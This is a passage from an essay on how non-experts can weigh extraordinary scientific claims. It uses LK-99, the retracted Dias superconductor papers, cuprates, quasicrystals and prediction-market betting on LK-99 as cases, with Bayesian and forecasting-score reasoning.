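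There is a good case for this. Reasonable choices of reference class put the starting probability for LK-99 between about 2% and 16%, which changes the odds by a factor of nine. Choosing between likelihood ratios of 3 and 100 for a single graph changes them by a factor of 33, and specialists can help with that choice in an afternoon. The questions also help identify useful experiments, because a test is most informative where the two explanations predict different results. Yudkowsky did consider priors, asking how probable each explanation would have seemed before anyone saw the data.

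Likelihood ratios give no probability without starting odds, and Yudkowsky had already been betting on the question. Comparing the best available explanations also puts the doubter at a disadvantage. From the first day, the believer could explain the results by saying that the material superconducts. The doubter had to explain graphs from samples that no outsider had examined, before anyone had traced the results to copper sulphide. "Some mistake that nobody has found yet" was the more probable explanation, but it sounds evasive beside a definite one.

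A base rate accounts for that unknown mistake because it measures how often earlier claims failed, whether or not anyone discovered why. Someone who could not answer Yudkowsky's questions in early August 2023 therefore had no reason to move far from the base rate. Failing to think of an ordinary cause for the graph was weak evidence that there was none, especially for someone who had never wired up a sample.

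## When expert doubt deserves deference, and when experts have been wrong

Most people who followed LK-99 could not judge a resistance graph for themselves, so they had to choose which physicists to believe. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what could justify a novice in trusting one expert over another when the two contradict each other on a subject the novice does not understand.

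### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thought a novice could consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, and the experts' credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Each of these helps in judging claims of a physics breakthrough but can also mislead.

Novices have trouble judging the arguments directly because they cannot tell, for example, whether a transition one degree wide is suspicious. Goldman suggested watching how experts respond to each other's objections. An expert who answers every objection probably has a better case than one who leaves some unanswered, though a quick reply may only show skill at debating. In physics, a better sign is whether a team lets other people examine its data and apparatus. Mikhail Eremets led the group in Germany that found superconductivity in hydrogen sulphide. *Allegations of Scientific Misconduct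 Mount as Physicist Makes His Biggest Claim Yet* (Garisto, 2023) reports that when Paul Chu asked to see the work, Eremets gave him immediate access to the laboratory. The LK-99 team would not hand over a sample until a journal had reviewed its paper.

Counting experts works only if they form their opinions at least partly on their own. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers accept whatever he believes. Once the guru has accepted a claim,

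*P*(follower agrees, if the claim is true) = *P*(follower agrees, if the claim is false).

If followers would agree with their guru whether or not the guru was right, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Similarly, physicists who praise a result after reading the same paper add little evidence unless they have checked something in it.

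Credentials show who is qualified to speak, but they seldom settle a dispute in physics because both sides usually have doctorates and university posts. Each side's interests are more informative, since a claimant may have a company or a patent at stake and a critic may have a rival theory. A novice should pay particular attention to doubt from people who would benefit if the claim were true. For example, specialists who have spent their careers trying to raise the critical temperature have little to gain from calling a room-temperature superconductor impossible.

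Goldman had most hope for track records. A novice can check some of an expert's past judgments, because some statements that only experts can assess when they are made become easy for anyone to check later. For example, people who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. Claims about new materials often become easy to check in the same way, once other laboratories have either made the material or failed to. A good record on one kind of question may still mean little on another.

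### Three kinds of doubt

It also helps to ask why experts doubt a claim. A physicist may think that such claims usually fail, that this measurement has a particular flaw, or that theory forbids the result. The claim about a nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride that Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester announced in March 2023 drew all three kinds of doubt.

James Hamlin of the University of Florida doubted Dias's claim because it was his second of this kind. Finding one room-temperature superconductor would be "like winning the lottery", Hamlin told Undark in *A Potential Triumph in Physics, Dogged by Accusation and Doubt* (2023). Other critics pointed to the resistance graph, where the team might have created the fall to zero by subtracting a background. Artem Oganov, a materials scientist in Moscow, made a chemical argument in Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature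 Superconductor Study*. With about three hydrogen atoms for each lutetium atom, he said, the lutetium would tend to give an electron to each hydrogen, producing a kind of salt that would be an insulator or a very poor metal.

Doubt based on the odds requires no special knowledge of the paper and applies equally to every claim of the same type. An objection to a measurement concerns only one claim, and other people can check whether the objection is right. An objection based on theory is only as reliable as the theory, and a novice can rarely tell how well physicists have tested that theory in the relevant conditions.

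### The 2020 paper and Hirsch's objections

Dias's first claim appeared in *Nature* on 14 October 2020. His team reported superconductivity at about 288 K and 267 GPa in carbonaceous sulphur hydride (CSH), a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen. Most of the physicists who commented early on were pleased, and Eremets called Dias to congratulate him. *Time* put Dias on a list of rising stars, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the work, cited room-temperature superconductivity under pressure when it invited new research proposals in January 2021.

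Jorge Hirsch, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, disbelieved the paper on the day it came out. Within a week he and Frank Marsiglio of the University of Alberta had sent *Nature* a comment on the resistance data. In superconductors of this type, resistance normally falls over a range of several degrees, and a magnetic field widens that range. In CSH, the range was only about 0.5% of the critical temperature, and it stayed narrow in a magnetic field. *Nature* published the comment 310 days after receiving it.

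Hirsch then turned to the magnetic evidence. In a high-pressure experiment the sample's own signal is tiny, so the result depends heavily on the background that researchers subtract:

clean signal = raw signal − background.

The paper showed clean curves at five pressures but a raw curve only at a sixth, so readers could not work out the background. Hirsch (2021), in *On the ac magnetic susceptibility of a room temperature superconductor*, explained that the one raw curve was also odd. It dropped at about 147 K, as it should for a superconductor, and then climbed above its starting level within two degrees. If the sample was superconducting, the signal should have stayed low. The background could explain the rise only if it happened to change sharply at almost exactly the sample's critical temperature.

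The curve reminded Hirsch of one in a 2009 paper on the metal europium, although europium's supposed transition was at about 2 K. The same physicist had made magnetic measurements for both papers. Hirsch asked for the europium data in November 2020 and received them 244 days later from Hamlin, a co-author of the paper. Hamlin told Garisto that he opened the files expecting to prove Hirsch wrong. He found "one issue after another", including a stretch of data that seemed to have been copied from one temperature range to another. *Physical Review Letters* retracted the europium paper in December 2021, and when another co-author repeated the experiment, the metal did not superconduct.

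### Obstacles to checking the data

Getting the CSH data took longer. Dias turned down Hirsch's request in November 2020, writing that the data might contain patentable inventions and that Hirsch's pending comment made the request unreasonable. *Nature*'s policy required authors to share data, and one of the journal's editors asked Dias for them without success. In July 2021 the journal declined to publish Hirsch's critique of the magnetic measurements. It later added a notice about "undeclared access restrictions" on the data, Chemistry World reported.

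The NSF accepted that Dias would share the data once his patents were settled. When Hirsch complained to the agency's inspector general, the office replied within a day that it would take no action. The journal *Physica C* published his paper, whose subtitle called the result a "probable scientific fraud", then temporarily withdrew it. Hirsch's *Timeline of my involvement with CSH, the first room-temperature superconductor* lists eight submissions that the preprint server arXiv blocked between December 2021 and September 2022. According to Undark, arXiv's moderators also removed one of his critiques for unprofessional language and temporarily banned him.

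Some of these decisions had a defensible reason, since Hirsch was accusing named colleagues before he had seen their data, and he admitted in 2021 that he could not prove fraud. But together they meant that a reader of *Nature* in summer 2021 would not have known that the team was withholding the evidence behind a main part of its claim.

### What the noise revealed

In late 2021 Dias and his main collaborator, Ashkan Salamat of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, released the magnetic data in *Standard Superconductivity in Carbonaceous Sulfur Hydride*. Van der Marel and Hirsch (2022) analyzed the published curves in *Extended Comment on Nature 586, 373 (2020) by E. Snider et al* and argued that they did not match the team's description of how it had obtained them.

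Their argument used the random noise that every measurement contains. If the raw signal and the background come from separate measurements, their noise is independent, and subtracting one from the other adds the variances:

Var(clean) = Var(raw) + Var.

The clean signal should therefore be at least as noisy as either of the others, but the published signal was less noisy. Dias and Salamat replied that they had constructed the background, although the *Nature* paper stated that they had measured it. A constructed background can be perfectly smooth, so the objection failed.

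Dirk van der Marel, a physicist at the University of Geneva, got a better test from a comment on Reddit. The test checks which signals share the same noise.

| Pair of signals | Expected after subtracting an independent background | Found in the released data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and background | Unrelated noise | Related noise |
| Raw and clean | Related noise | Related noise |
| Background and clean | Related noise | Unrelated noise |

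In the released data, the raw signal shares noise with both the clean curve and the background, but those two share none with each other. This pattern would result if someone started with the clean curve and added a background to it. Hamlin told Garisto that it was easy to see how one could get the raw data from the published data in this way. *Nature* retracted the paper on 26 September 2022, citing how the team had processed the data, and all nine authors objected. Dias maintained that the data were valid and that the team's only failing was not disclosing a non-standard method.

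By then other laboratories had tried to make CSH. Eremets gave up after six months. Alexander Goncharov's team at the Carnegie Institution made a similar compound, but only by changing the recipe. Both had asked Dias for help and said they received none. Russell Hemley, who had worked with Dias, replied that the synthesis was tricky and that he could conclude little from these failures. That was a fair point about the failures, but it could not explain the noise.

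### The 2023 paper and the end of the affair

On 8 March 2023 *Nature* published the claim that lutetium hydride superconducts at up to 294 K at a pressure of only about 1 GPa. The team reported zero resistance, expulsion of magnetic field and a feature in the specific heat, which are all the signs that specialists ask for. Requiring these signs guards against honest mistakes, but not against unreliable data.

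Hirsch (2023), in *Enormous variation in homogeneity and other anomalous features of room temperature superconductor*, found that the width of the transition was 13% of the critical temperature in one sample of the claimed superconductor and 0.014% in another. The team that claimed it had blamed the wide transition on unevenness in the material, which would make the second sample about a thousand times more uniform than the first, even though they were prepared in a similar way. The resistance of the sample with the wide transition showed no hint of superconductivity until the team subtracted a background. The narrow transition occurred at different temperatures on cooling and warming, which should not happen in a superconductor.

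Several laboratories tried to make the compound and found no superconductivity. According to Banks (2023), in *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions*, Hemley's group did report a transition at up to 276 K, but in samples that Dias's team had supplied. This was a second measurement of the same material, so it did not show that anyone else could make it.

Meanwhile, Hamlin noticed that a graph in a 2021 paper by Dias and others on manganese sulphide matched a graph for a different material in Dias's doctoral thesis. Simon Kimber, a co-author who had never met Dias, asked *Physical Review Letters* to retract the paper. Two of the journal's four investigators described "apparent data fabrication" followed by an attempt to hide it, as quoted in Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct*. The journal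 retracted the paper in August 2023 with the agreement of every author except Dias.

Eight of the lutetium paper's eleven authors, including Salamat, then asked *Nature* to withdraw it. They wrote that it misrepresented the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. *Nature* retracted it on 7 November 2023, eight months after publication. In June 2024 *Physical Review Letters* retracted a claim of superconductivity at 262 K in yttrium hydride. Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024) counted this as Dias's fifth retraction. Other groups' results on yttrium hydrides do not depend on that paper.

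The University of Rochester had held three inquiries into the CSH paper and its retraction. Each time it reported no evidence of misconduct and published no details. The NSF then demanded a new investigation, which external experts carried out. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that the university removed Dias from his laboratory in August 2023 and barred him from supervising graduate students. The investigators' report, which became public in 2024, concluded that it was "more likely than not that research misconduct occurred" and described a pattern going back to his time as a student. Kimber quotes these findings in an angry memoir, *This has got to be bullshit*. Dias has denied wrongdoing. By November 2024 he no longer worked at Rochester.

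The same institution ran all three inquiries and had an interest in the outcome, so a novice would have been wrong to count them as three independent opinions. In 2023 the institution released a promotional video about the lutetium result that featured the dean to whom Kimber had reported his concerns about misconduct.

### What peer review certified

Publication in *Nature* was some evidence in the lutetium paper's favor. The journal's chief physical sciences editor, Karl Ziemelis, told Scientific American that expert reviewers had raised questions about the paper and that later revisions had largely resolved them. But he said peer review cannot detect whether a paper "accurately reflects the research as it was undertaken". Referees judge the manuscript and whatever data they receive, without repeating the experiment or watching anyone do it.

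A journal's acceptance of a paper is therefore better evidence against some errors than others. A referee may notice a missing control or a wrong unit, but is much less able to detect numbers that did not come from the stated measurement. Even David Ceperley, the University of Illinois physicist whom *Nature* asked to write a commentary on the lutetium paper, had not seen the data files or the referees' comments. He told Banks that reviewers could have found problems that he learned about only after publication.

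Specialists took 25 days to reach a consensus against the LK-99 claim, which had not been peer reviewed, while *Nature* took nearly two years to retract the CSH paper. Making LK-99 required only a furnace and some powders, so dozens of laboratories could test it. Few could test CSH, and the CSH team did not share its data. For a novice, the number of laboratories able to check a claim matters more than the prestige of the journal that published it.

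### How much Hirsch's success should count

Hirsch, who objected to the CSH claim, thinks that none of the high-pressure hydrides superconduct at high temperatures. In the standard theory of superconductivity, known as BCS theory after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, vibrations of the crystal cause electrons to pair. Light hydrogen atoms vibrate fast, which should allow a high critical temperature. Hirsch doubts that BCS theory correctly describes any real material. High-temperature superconductivity in hydrides conflicts with the rival theory he has long promoted, which is based on holes, the gaps left by missing electrons.

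Most of the field disagrees with him. Separate groups have reproduced Eremets's early results. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Why Is Superconductivity Research Plagued by Controversy?* estimated that everybody would accept five to ten or more high-pressure hydrides as superconductors. Lilia Boeri, a theorist in Rome, told Garisto that calculations based on the standard theory had come within 5% of the measured critical temperatures of other hydrides. The same methods found no structure that could explain CSH. Because the theory had already succeeded with similar materials, her doubt about CSH was stronger than a general appeal to theory.

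Hirsch would have rejected a claim about CSH whether it was true or false, so his rejection had a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the agreement of the guru's follower. His being right when the field was wrong therefore gives little reason to expect him to be right again. The evidence was in the specific faults he found. Van der Marel could check them without sharing Hirsch's theory, and so could Hamlin, who had begun by expecting to refute Hirsch.

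The failure of CSH supports, a little, Hirsch's wider view that no hydride superconducts at high temperatures. If he is right, the CSH claim was certain to be false. If some hydrides do superconduct at high temperatures, the claim might still have had a 50% to 90% chance of being false. The likelihood ratio is therefore between 1.1 and 2, so someone who had given Hirsch's view a 3% chance should raise it to between 3.3% and 5.8%.

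Hirsch also argues that the resistance curves of the other hydrides look much like those from Dias's laboratory, so the same artefacts might explain them all. This would be a good argument if Dias's curves came from an honest error common to high-pressure experiments, but not if someone altered or invented the data, because they would try to make it look like data from a real superconductor.

Hirsch's success should make other physicists take his next objection to a particular data set seriously. It is much weaker evidence about BCS theory. Peter Hirschfeld, a theorist at the University of Florida, made a similar distinction when Undark asked whether Hirsch was the boy who cried wolf: "sometimes the wolves have been there, and other times they haven't".

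Hirsch's rival theory gave him a reason to find fault with the paper, and Goldman's advice about interests might have led a novice to ignore him. But the theory also gave him a reason to keep asking for data for more than a year when, as he noted, few researchers want to spend their time checking colleagues for fraud. A critic's bias is a good reason to look for confirmation from someone who doesn't share it. Hirsch wrote in 2021 that his own theory fails if experiments establish that hydrides are high-temperature superconductors, and most of his colleagues think experiments have already established this.

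### The cuprates: a few months of doubt

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory near Zurich submitted their first paper on a superconducting copper oxide in April 1986. They called it "Possible High Tc Superconductivity" because they had seen the resistance fall at around 30 K but had not yet measured the Meissner effect. The paper appeared in a German journal in September, and few physicists took much notice.

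It was reasonable to doubt the claim. Earlier reports of surprisingly high critical temperatures had come to nothing, and many theorists believed that electron pairing through crystal vibrations could not work much above 30 K. Ceramic oxides also seemed unlikely superconductors because many are insulators.

The doubt ended quickly because the material was easy to make. By the end of November a group at the University of Tokyo had prepared it and seen the Meissner effect, and was identifying which compound in the mixture was responsible. Koichi Kitazawa, whom Robert Cava later credited with the nickname "USO", belonged to that group and presented its results in Boston in early December. Chu's laboratory in Houston had also reproduced the transition. Most specialists were convinced about three months after publication.

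In March 1987 physicists crowded into a New York hotel for a session on the new materials, later known as the "Woodstock of physics". Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that autumn. Banks contrasts the New York session with Dias's presentation of lutetium hydride in Las Vegas, which ended without celebration or questions. Several laboratories already had samples of the superconductor by the time of the New York session, whereas the Las Vegas audience had only Dias's word and knew that *Nature* had retracted his previous claim.

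The supposed limit of about 30 K failed a second time when hydrogen sulphide turned out to superconduct at 203 K. Most physicists think vibrations do cause the pairing in that material, so the limit should have applied to it. Theorists had wrongly assumed that a limit on the metals they knew applied to every material in which vibrations cause pairing.

### Quasicrystals: a theorem with a hidden assumption

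Doubt about quasicrystals lasted longer. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots, which normally means that the atoms form a regular crystal. But the pattern looked the same after a turn of 36 degrees, and crystallographers had proved that no such crystal could have this symmetry.

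The proof is short. A crystal was then understood to be a pattern of atoms that repeats at regular intervals, so its points form a lattice. A rotation by an angle *θ* that leaves the lattice unchanged must move every lattice point to another one. If we write the rotation as a matrix, using the lattice's own steps as units, every entry is therefore a whole number. The sum of the diagonal entries is then a whole number too, and for a rotation in a plane that sum is always 2 cos *θ*. So

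2 cos *θ* = −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2,

which allows turns of 180, 120, 90, 60 and 360 degrees. For 36 degrees, 2 cos *θ* is about 1.618, so a repeating lattice cannot have this symmetry.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. Roger Penrose had shown in the 1970s that two shapes of tile can cover a plane in an orderly way without the pattern ever repeating. Atoms can form similar patterns in three dimensions and still produce sharp spots.

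Shechtman's colleagues mostly suspected twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at different angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. He had looked for twins and found none. By his account, the head of his research group gave him a textbook on crystallography and later asked him to leave the group. One journal rejected a paper on the alloy. He published the result in *Physical Review Letters* in November 1984 with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn. A few weeks later, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such structures and named them quasicrystals.

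Other laboratories soon made the alloy and saw the same pattern, but Linus Pauling still denied that it was a quasicrystal. He was perhaps the most famous chemist alive, with Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, and he had worked out many crystal structures himself. Shechtman recalled him saying that there were no quasicrystals, only "quasi-scientists". Pauling proposed instead that the alloy consisted of twinned cubic crystals with very large repeating units, each holding 820 atoms in a 1987 version of the proposal.

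Pauling's explanation was specific enough to test. In 1987 researchers in France and Japan grew quasicrystals large enough for precise X-ray measurements, which persuaded most of the crystallographers who still had doubts. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography dropped the requirement of repetition from its definition of a crystal. Pauling kept proposing twinned structures until shortly before he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

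Most specialists' mistaken doubt lasted about three months after publication for cuprates and about three years for quasicrystals. Accepting cuprates meant revising an estimate of how high the critical temperature could go, while accepting quasicrystals meant changing the definition of "crystal". In both cases the doubt ended because other people could make the material and improve it, which nobody outside Dias's circle managed to do with CSH.

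### Which kind of doubt has the best record

No one has kept a systematic score, but the cases covered so far allow a rough comparison.

| Reason for doubt | Held up | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Such claims usually fail | LK-99 and the earlier room-temperature claims | Cuprates |
| This measurement has this flaw | Europium, CSH, lutetium hydride, LK-99 | Pauling's twinned crystals |
| Theory forbids it | Faster-than-light neutrinos, lutetium hydride | Cuprates, quasicrystals, Hirsch's case against all hydrides (in most specialists' view) |

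Doubting a claim because most claims like it fail is usually right, but it offers no way to identify the exceptions. Someone who rejected all 29 claims in the broader count of room-temperature reports and major discoveries would have been right 25 times (86%) but would have missed every discovery. A novice can reasonably start with this kind of doubt but should give it up when good evidence arrives.

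A specific objection to the measurement has the best record of the three at telling good claims from bad ones. It addresses the claim itself, and people who disagree about theory can still check it. It can also be shown to be wrong, as Pauling's was when larger crystals became available. A novice can follow much of this without understanding the physics, by checking whether the critic has named a fault, whether other experts confirm it and whether the original team can answer it.

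Objections from theory have the most mixed record. They deserve great weight when the theory has passed precise tests in similar conditions, as relativity had before the neutrino result and hydride calculations had before CSH. They deserve less when theorists extend a rule to a new type of material. The experts who doubted cuprates and quasicrystals understood their theories well but had not noticed which assumptions would fail for the new materials.

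Expert doubt deserves the most deference when independent specialists agree on a particular fault, some of them would have liked the claim to be true, and the team withholds what others need to check it. Weaker doubt can also be worth following for a while. A novice who sided with the sceptics about superconductivity in cuprates in September 1986 would have been wrong until December, but would have lost very little by waiting.

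### Why people remember the vindicated

People who want to show that experts reject new ideas often cite Bednorz, Müller and Shechtman, who all met disbelief before winning Nobel Prizes for their discoveries. Failed claims rarely end so clearly. Other laboratories can't reproduce the result, the original researchers stop publishing on it, and after a few years only specialists remember it. Cold fusion is an exception because its rise and fall were so public.

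Selective memory can make researchers who defy expert opinion seem far more likely to be right than they are. Suppose 1,000 researchers do so and 10 of them are right. If later generations remember 9 of those 10 but only 1% of the other 990, they will know of about 9 who were right and 10 who were wrong. Nearly half of the researchers they remember will have been right, although the true rate was 1%. Carl Sagan made the same point in *Broca's Brain* by observing that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

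The scientists who were proved right were also less isolated than the stories suggest. Müller was a senior scientist at one of the world's leading industrial laboratories, and Shechtman's co-author Cahn was among the most respected materials scientists of his time. Müller and Shechtman both published recipes that others could follow, so no one had to take their results on trust.

Correct doubters are forgotten even more completely. Small gold particles often seem to have fivefold symmetry, and microscopists had shown before 1982 that they are really twinned crystals. Pauling was applying an explanation that had already proved right in cases few people outside the field have heard of.

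## What the betting on LK-99 showed about forecasting

Thousands of people bet publicly on LK-99 in the summer of 2023, so a novice who could not judge the papers and did not know which physicists to believe could also look up the odds. Those odds were much too high for about a week, even though they seemed to combine everything anyone knew into one number.

### How bets become a probability

In a prediction market, a YES contract pays a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability *p* expects the contract to pay *p* dollars on average, so it is worth buying at any price below that. A NO contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen and costs $1 minus the YES price. If YES costs 40 cents, a trader who gives the event a 2% chance can buy NO for 60 cents and expect it to pay 98 cents on average. Such purchases push the YES price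 down, while optimists buying YES push it up. If the two sides balance at 40 cents, people read that price as a 40% chance.

The market price weights opinions by the money behind them, so it can differ from the average trader's belief. Buyers also don't have to think the event is likely. Someone who gave LK-99 a 2% chance could sensibly have bought YES at 30 cents if they expected to sell it at 50 cents the next day.

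Three of the sites that took bets on LK-99 were markets of this kind. Manifold uses play money called mana. According to the forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023), new users started with 500 free mana and could convert mana only into charitable donations, at 100 mana to the dollar. Polymarket traders use a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and a settlement with the US regulator barred the site from serving Americans. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange that takes ordinary dollars.

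On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores forecasters for accuracy once the answer is known. Nobody can gain influence by betting more or profit by selling to a more excited buyer.

### What each site asked

The sites posted different questions, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) left the decision to the user who wrote it. On 27 July that user explained that someone had to convincingly demonstrate zero resistance, a phase change and the Meissner effect, and that another laboratory getting "the same kinda sus data" would not be enough. The user also reserved the right to settle the bet at a probability between 0 and 100% if experts were split.

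Polymarket asked "Is the Room-Temp Superconductor real?" Its rules, as copied on nishio's personal wiki page *Polymarket*, required independent researchers to replicate the first preprint's results at least twice by the end of 2023. The rules did not specify which results, so a generous reader might have counted two half-levitating flakes as replications. Some of the price may have reflected the chance of such a ruling.

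Kalshi's *SUPERCON* contract had little to do with LK-99. Its terms required a paper in a well-ranked journal reporting a material with a critical temperature above 296 K, a very low resistivity and the Meissner effect. The material "need not be LK-99", and work from the Korean authors' institutions did not count. The rules did not require ambient pressure, as traders were told on Manifold's *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?*. Nor did they require the published result to be replicated. Ranga Dias's lutetium hydride paper had claimed 294 K. A similar paper with a figure a few degrees higher could have triggered a payout on a false result.

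On 26 July, Metaculus opened its main question, *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023), which concerned only the earliest attempt by an outside laboratory. On 1 August, it added a broader question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023).

| Site | What had to happen for YES | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
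| Manifold | A convincing demonstration that LK-99 superconducts | End of 2024 | No |
| Polymarket | Two independent replications of the preprint's results | End of 2023 | No |
| Kalshi | A journal paper reporting any superconductor above 296 K | End of 2024 | No |
| Metaculus, 26 July | Success in the first independent attempt | First attempt | No |
| Metaculus, 1 August | Success in any peer-reviewed attempt | End of 2024 | No |

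### The prices from July to August

On 31 July Scott Alexander, a blogger who had promoted prediction markets for years, compared the odds in his Astral Codex Ten post *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*. The odds on two large markets, with more than $200,000 in trades and 2,000 traders, were within one percentage point of each other. The odds on Metaculus were much lower.

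The New Delhi group posted the first replication attempt that same day and reported no bulk superconductivity. Metaculus settled its main question as No on 1 August. That day, investingLive's *Superconductor optimism grows as scientists find more signs that it's real* (2023) reported better-than-even odds on Polymarket. The price had jumped within hours of Sinéad Griffin's flat-band calculation, and the half-levitation video from Huazhong University appeared the same day. By 2 August the price on one market had briefly reached 60%.

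Those three pieces of news should have lowered the odds. The illustrative likelihood ratios used earlier were 1.2 for the calculation, 1.5 for a half-levitation video and 0.3 for a failed replication. Multiplied, they give about 0.5, which would cut a 30% chance to under 20%. Raising a 30% chance to 50% takes a combined ratio of 2.3. Traders seem to have given the exciting news far more weight than the failed replication.

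The price fell almost as quickly as it had risen. Within days it was 26%, Saleem reported in *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*. Saleem thought that was too low, mistakenly believing there had been "at least five" successful replications when there had been only videos and partial signs. Saleem also warned that, with little more than $1 million at stake, someone who owned the right Korean shares could profit by manipulating the odds.

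Some people bet on the price of LK-99 shares, and they could win without having any opinion about the material. Polymarket (2023) offered a contract on whether YES shares in its main LK-99 market would average between 15 and 65 cents on 6 August. It attracted 77 traders and $201,000, and the last trades listed were at about 99 cents for yes.

By 28 August, when Alexander reviewed the episode in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), the odds were between 5% and 10%. He put Manifold's peak in the 40s, and the peaks on Polymarket and Kalshi in the 40s to 50s. The axis of the long-run chart on Kalshi's *Room-temp superconductor validated in 2024?* stops at 40%, which suggests that the peak there was lower or very brief. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, wrote that its price "stayed well below 40%". Both accounts of Manifold could be right if the price spiked into the 40s but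 was usually lower. Either way, traders gave LK-99 odds several times higher than the few per cent that the record of earlier claims would have suggested.

### Why Metaculus's 10% was not the better forecast it seems

Metaculus forecasters gave the first attempt a 10% chance of success, and it would be easy to conclude that they were wiser than the traders. But the first attempt could have failed even if LK-99 were real. Ignoring false positives,

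*P*(first attempt succeeds) = *P*(LK-99 is real) × *P*(first attempt succeeds, if LK-99 is real).

A forecaster could have answered 10% by giving the material a 40% chance of being a superconductor and a hurried first attempt a 25% chance of working if it was, or by putting those chances at about 14% and 70%. The 417 forecasters on Metaculus also disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 4% to 27%. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that, apart from the stricter question, the raw Metaculus numbers "mirrored everyone else's".

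Metaculus's question about whether any peer-reviewed study would replicate the result was closer to what people were betting on in the markets. Its 489 forecasters gave a final probability of 0.1%, but by then laboratories had already settled the question.

### What a high price cost

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

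| Forecast | Score if the claim is false | Score if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

A forecast of 40% on LK-99 therefore scored sixteen times worse than one of 10%. This does not by itself show that 40% was unreasonable, because six out of ten claims that deserve a 40% forecast turn out to be false. LK-99's failure was only 1.6 times as likely if the right forecast was 4% as it was if the right forecast was 40%.

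The stronger criticism uses what people knew at the time. If a claim really has probability *p*, a forecast *f* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The *p*(1 − *p*) part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so nobody can avoid it. The rest comes from choosing the wrong number. If *p* is the base rate of 4%, this avoidable part is 0.13 for a forecast of 40% and 0.004 for a forecast of 10%. Someone who thinks LK-99 deserved 40% in early August has to explain why it was ten times as likely to be true as the claims before it.

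### Who bet which way

Chen gave his figures in a comment on neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. On Manifold, about twice as many people bet YES as NO, but the NO traders each bet about three times as much.

These figures can be checked against the price. Every YES share needs a matching NO share, so if everyone trades at the same price,

money on YES / money on NO = price / (1 − price).

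If two YES traders stake one unit each and one NO trader stakes three, the ratio is 2 to 3 and the price is exactly 40%. For a price of 30%, the average NO trader would have had to stake nearly five times as much as the average YES trader. So Chen's "three times" is probably a little low, if the price really was well below 40%. Counting each trader equally would have given LK-99 about a 67% chance, so weighting by money improved the forecast, though not enough.

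In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted who had placed the largest bets. Two of Manifold's founders, several of its most successful traders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) had bet NO. He recognised nobody of similar standing on the YES side. Alexander knew many of the people on his list and drew it up after the answer was known, but they had placed their bets beforehand.

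It is puzzling that the experienced traders did not push the price down to 5%, since anyone confident that LK-99 was false could have bought NO at 60 cents and made a 67% profit. Alexander bet 10,000 mana on Manifold and $100 on Kalshi against LK-99, and regretted making only $30. He would have bet more on Kalshi, but moving money into his account took too long. Americans could not legally use Polymarket, and anyone who bought NO might have had to wait until the end of 2023 or 2024 to be paid.

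Excitement also brought new money into Manifold. The site gave every new user free mana, its play money, so everyone who joined because of the story had something to bet. In a letter to investors, Manifold (2023) described LK-99 as its largest growth event, with 277,000 visitors in 30 days and a peak of 3,500 daily users. But play money cannot be the main explanation for the high price, since people risking real money on Polymarket pushed the price there at least as high.

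### Did agreement between markets mean anything?

Alexander was "heartened" to see two markets within a point of each other on 31 July. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the question was difficult and had no obvious prior, so the agreement suggested that the markets "really are doing their job". Four weeks later, he called them "dumb" in the same blog and concluded that they had followed media hype instead of expert opinion.

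His first inference would have been sound if the two groups of traders had formed their views separately. But they read the same posts, watched the same videos and could see each other's prices. A trader who noticed a gap between two real-money markets could buy in the cheaper one and sell in the dearer one, which closes the gap whether or not either price is sensible. On a play-money site the same trader could simply copy the other price. In terms of likelihood ratios,

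*P*(prices agree, if both are accurate) ≈ *P*(prices agree, if both follow the same excitement).

Like the agreement of a guru's followers, the matching prices were therefore almost no evidence of accuracy.

Manifold told its investors that changes in the odds "became a news item in themselves", which drew in more people. investingLive reported that the odds of a discovery were rising, citing Polymarket as evidence. Yudkowsky, in *My current LK99 questions*, recalled that he first bet because people online were confident of YES when the markets were not, and that he had relied on "market sentiment" before he studied the physics. A reader who took the physics news, the price and an article about the price as three reasons for hope was counting the same news three times.

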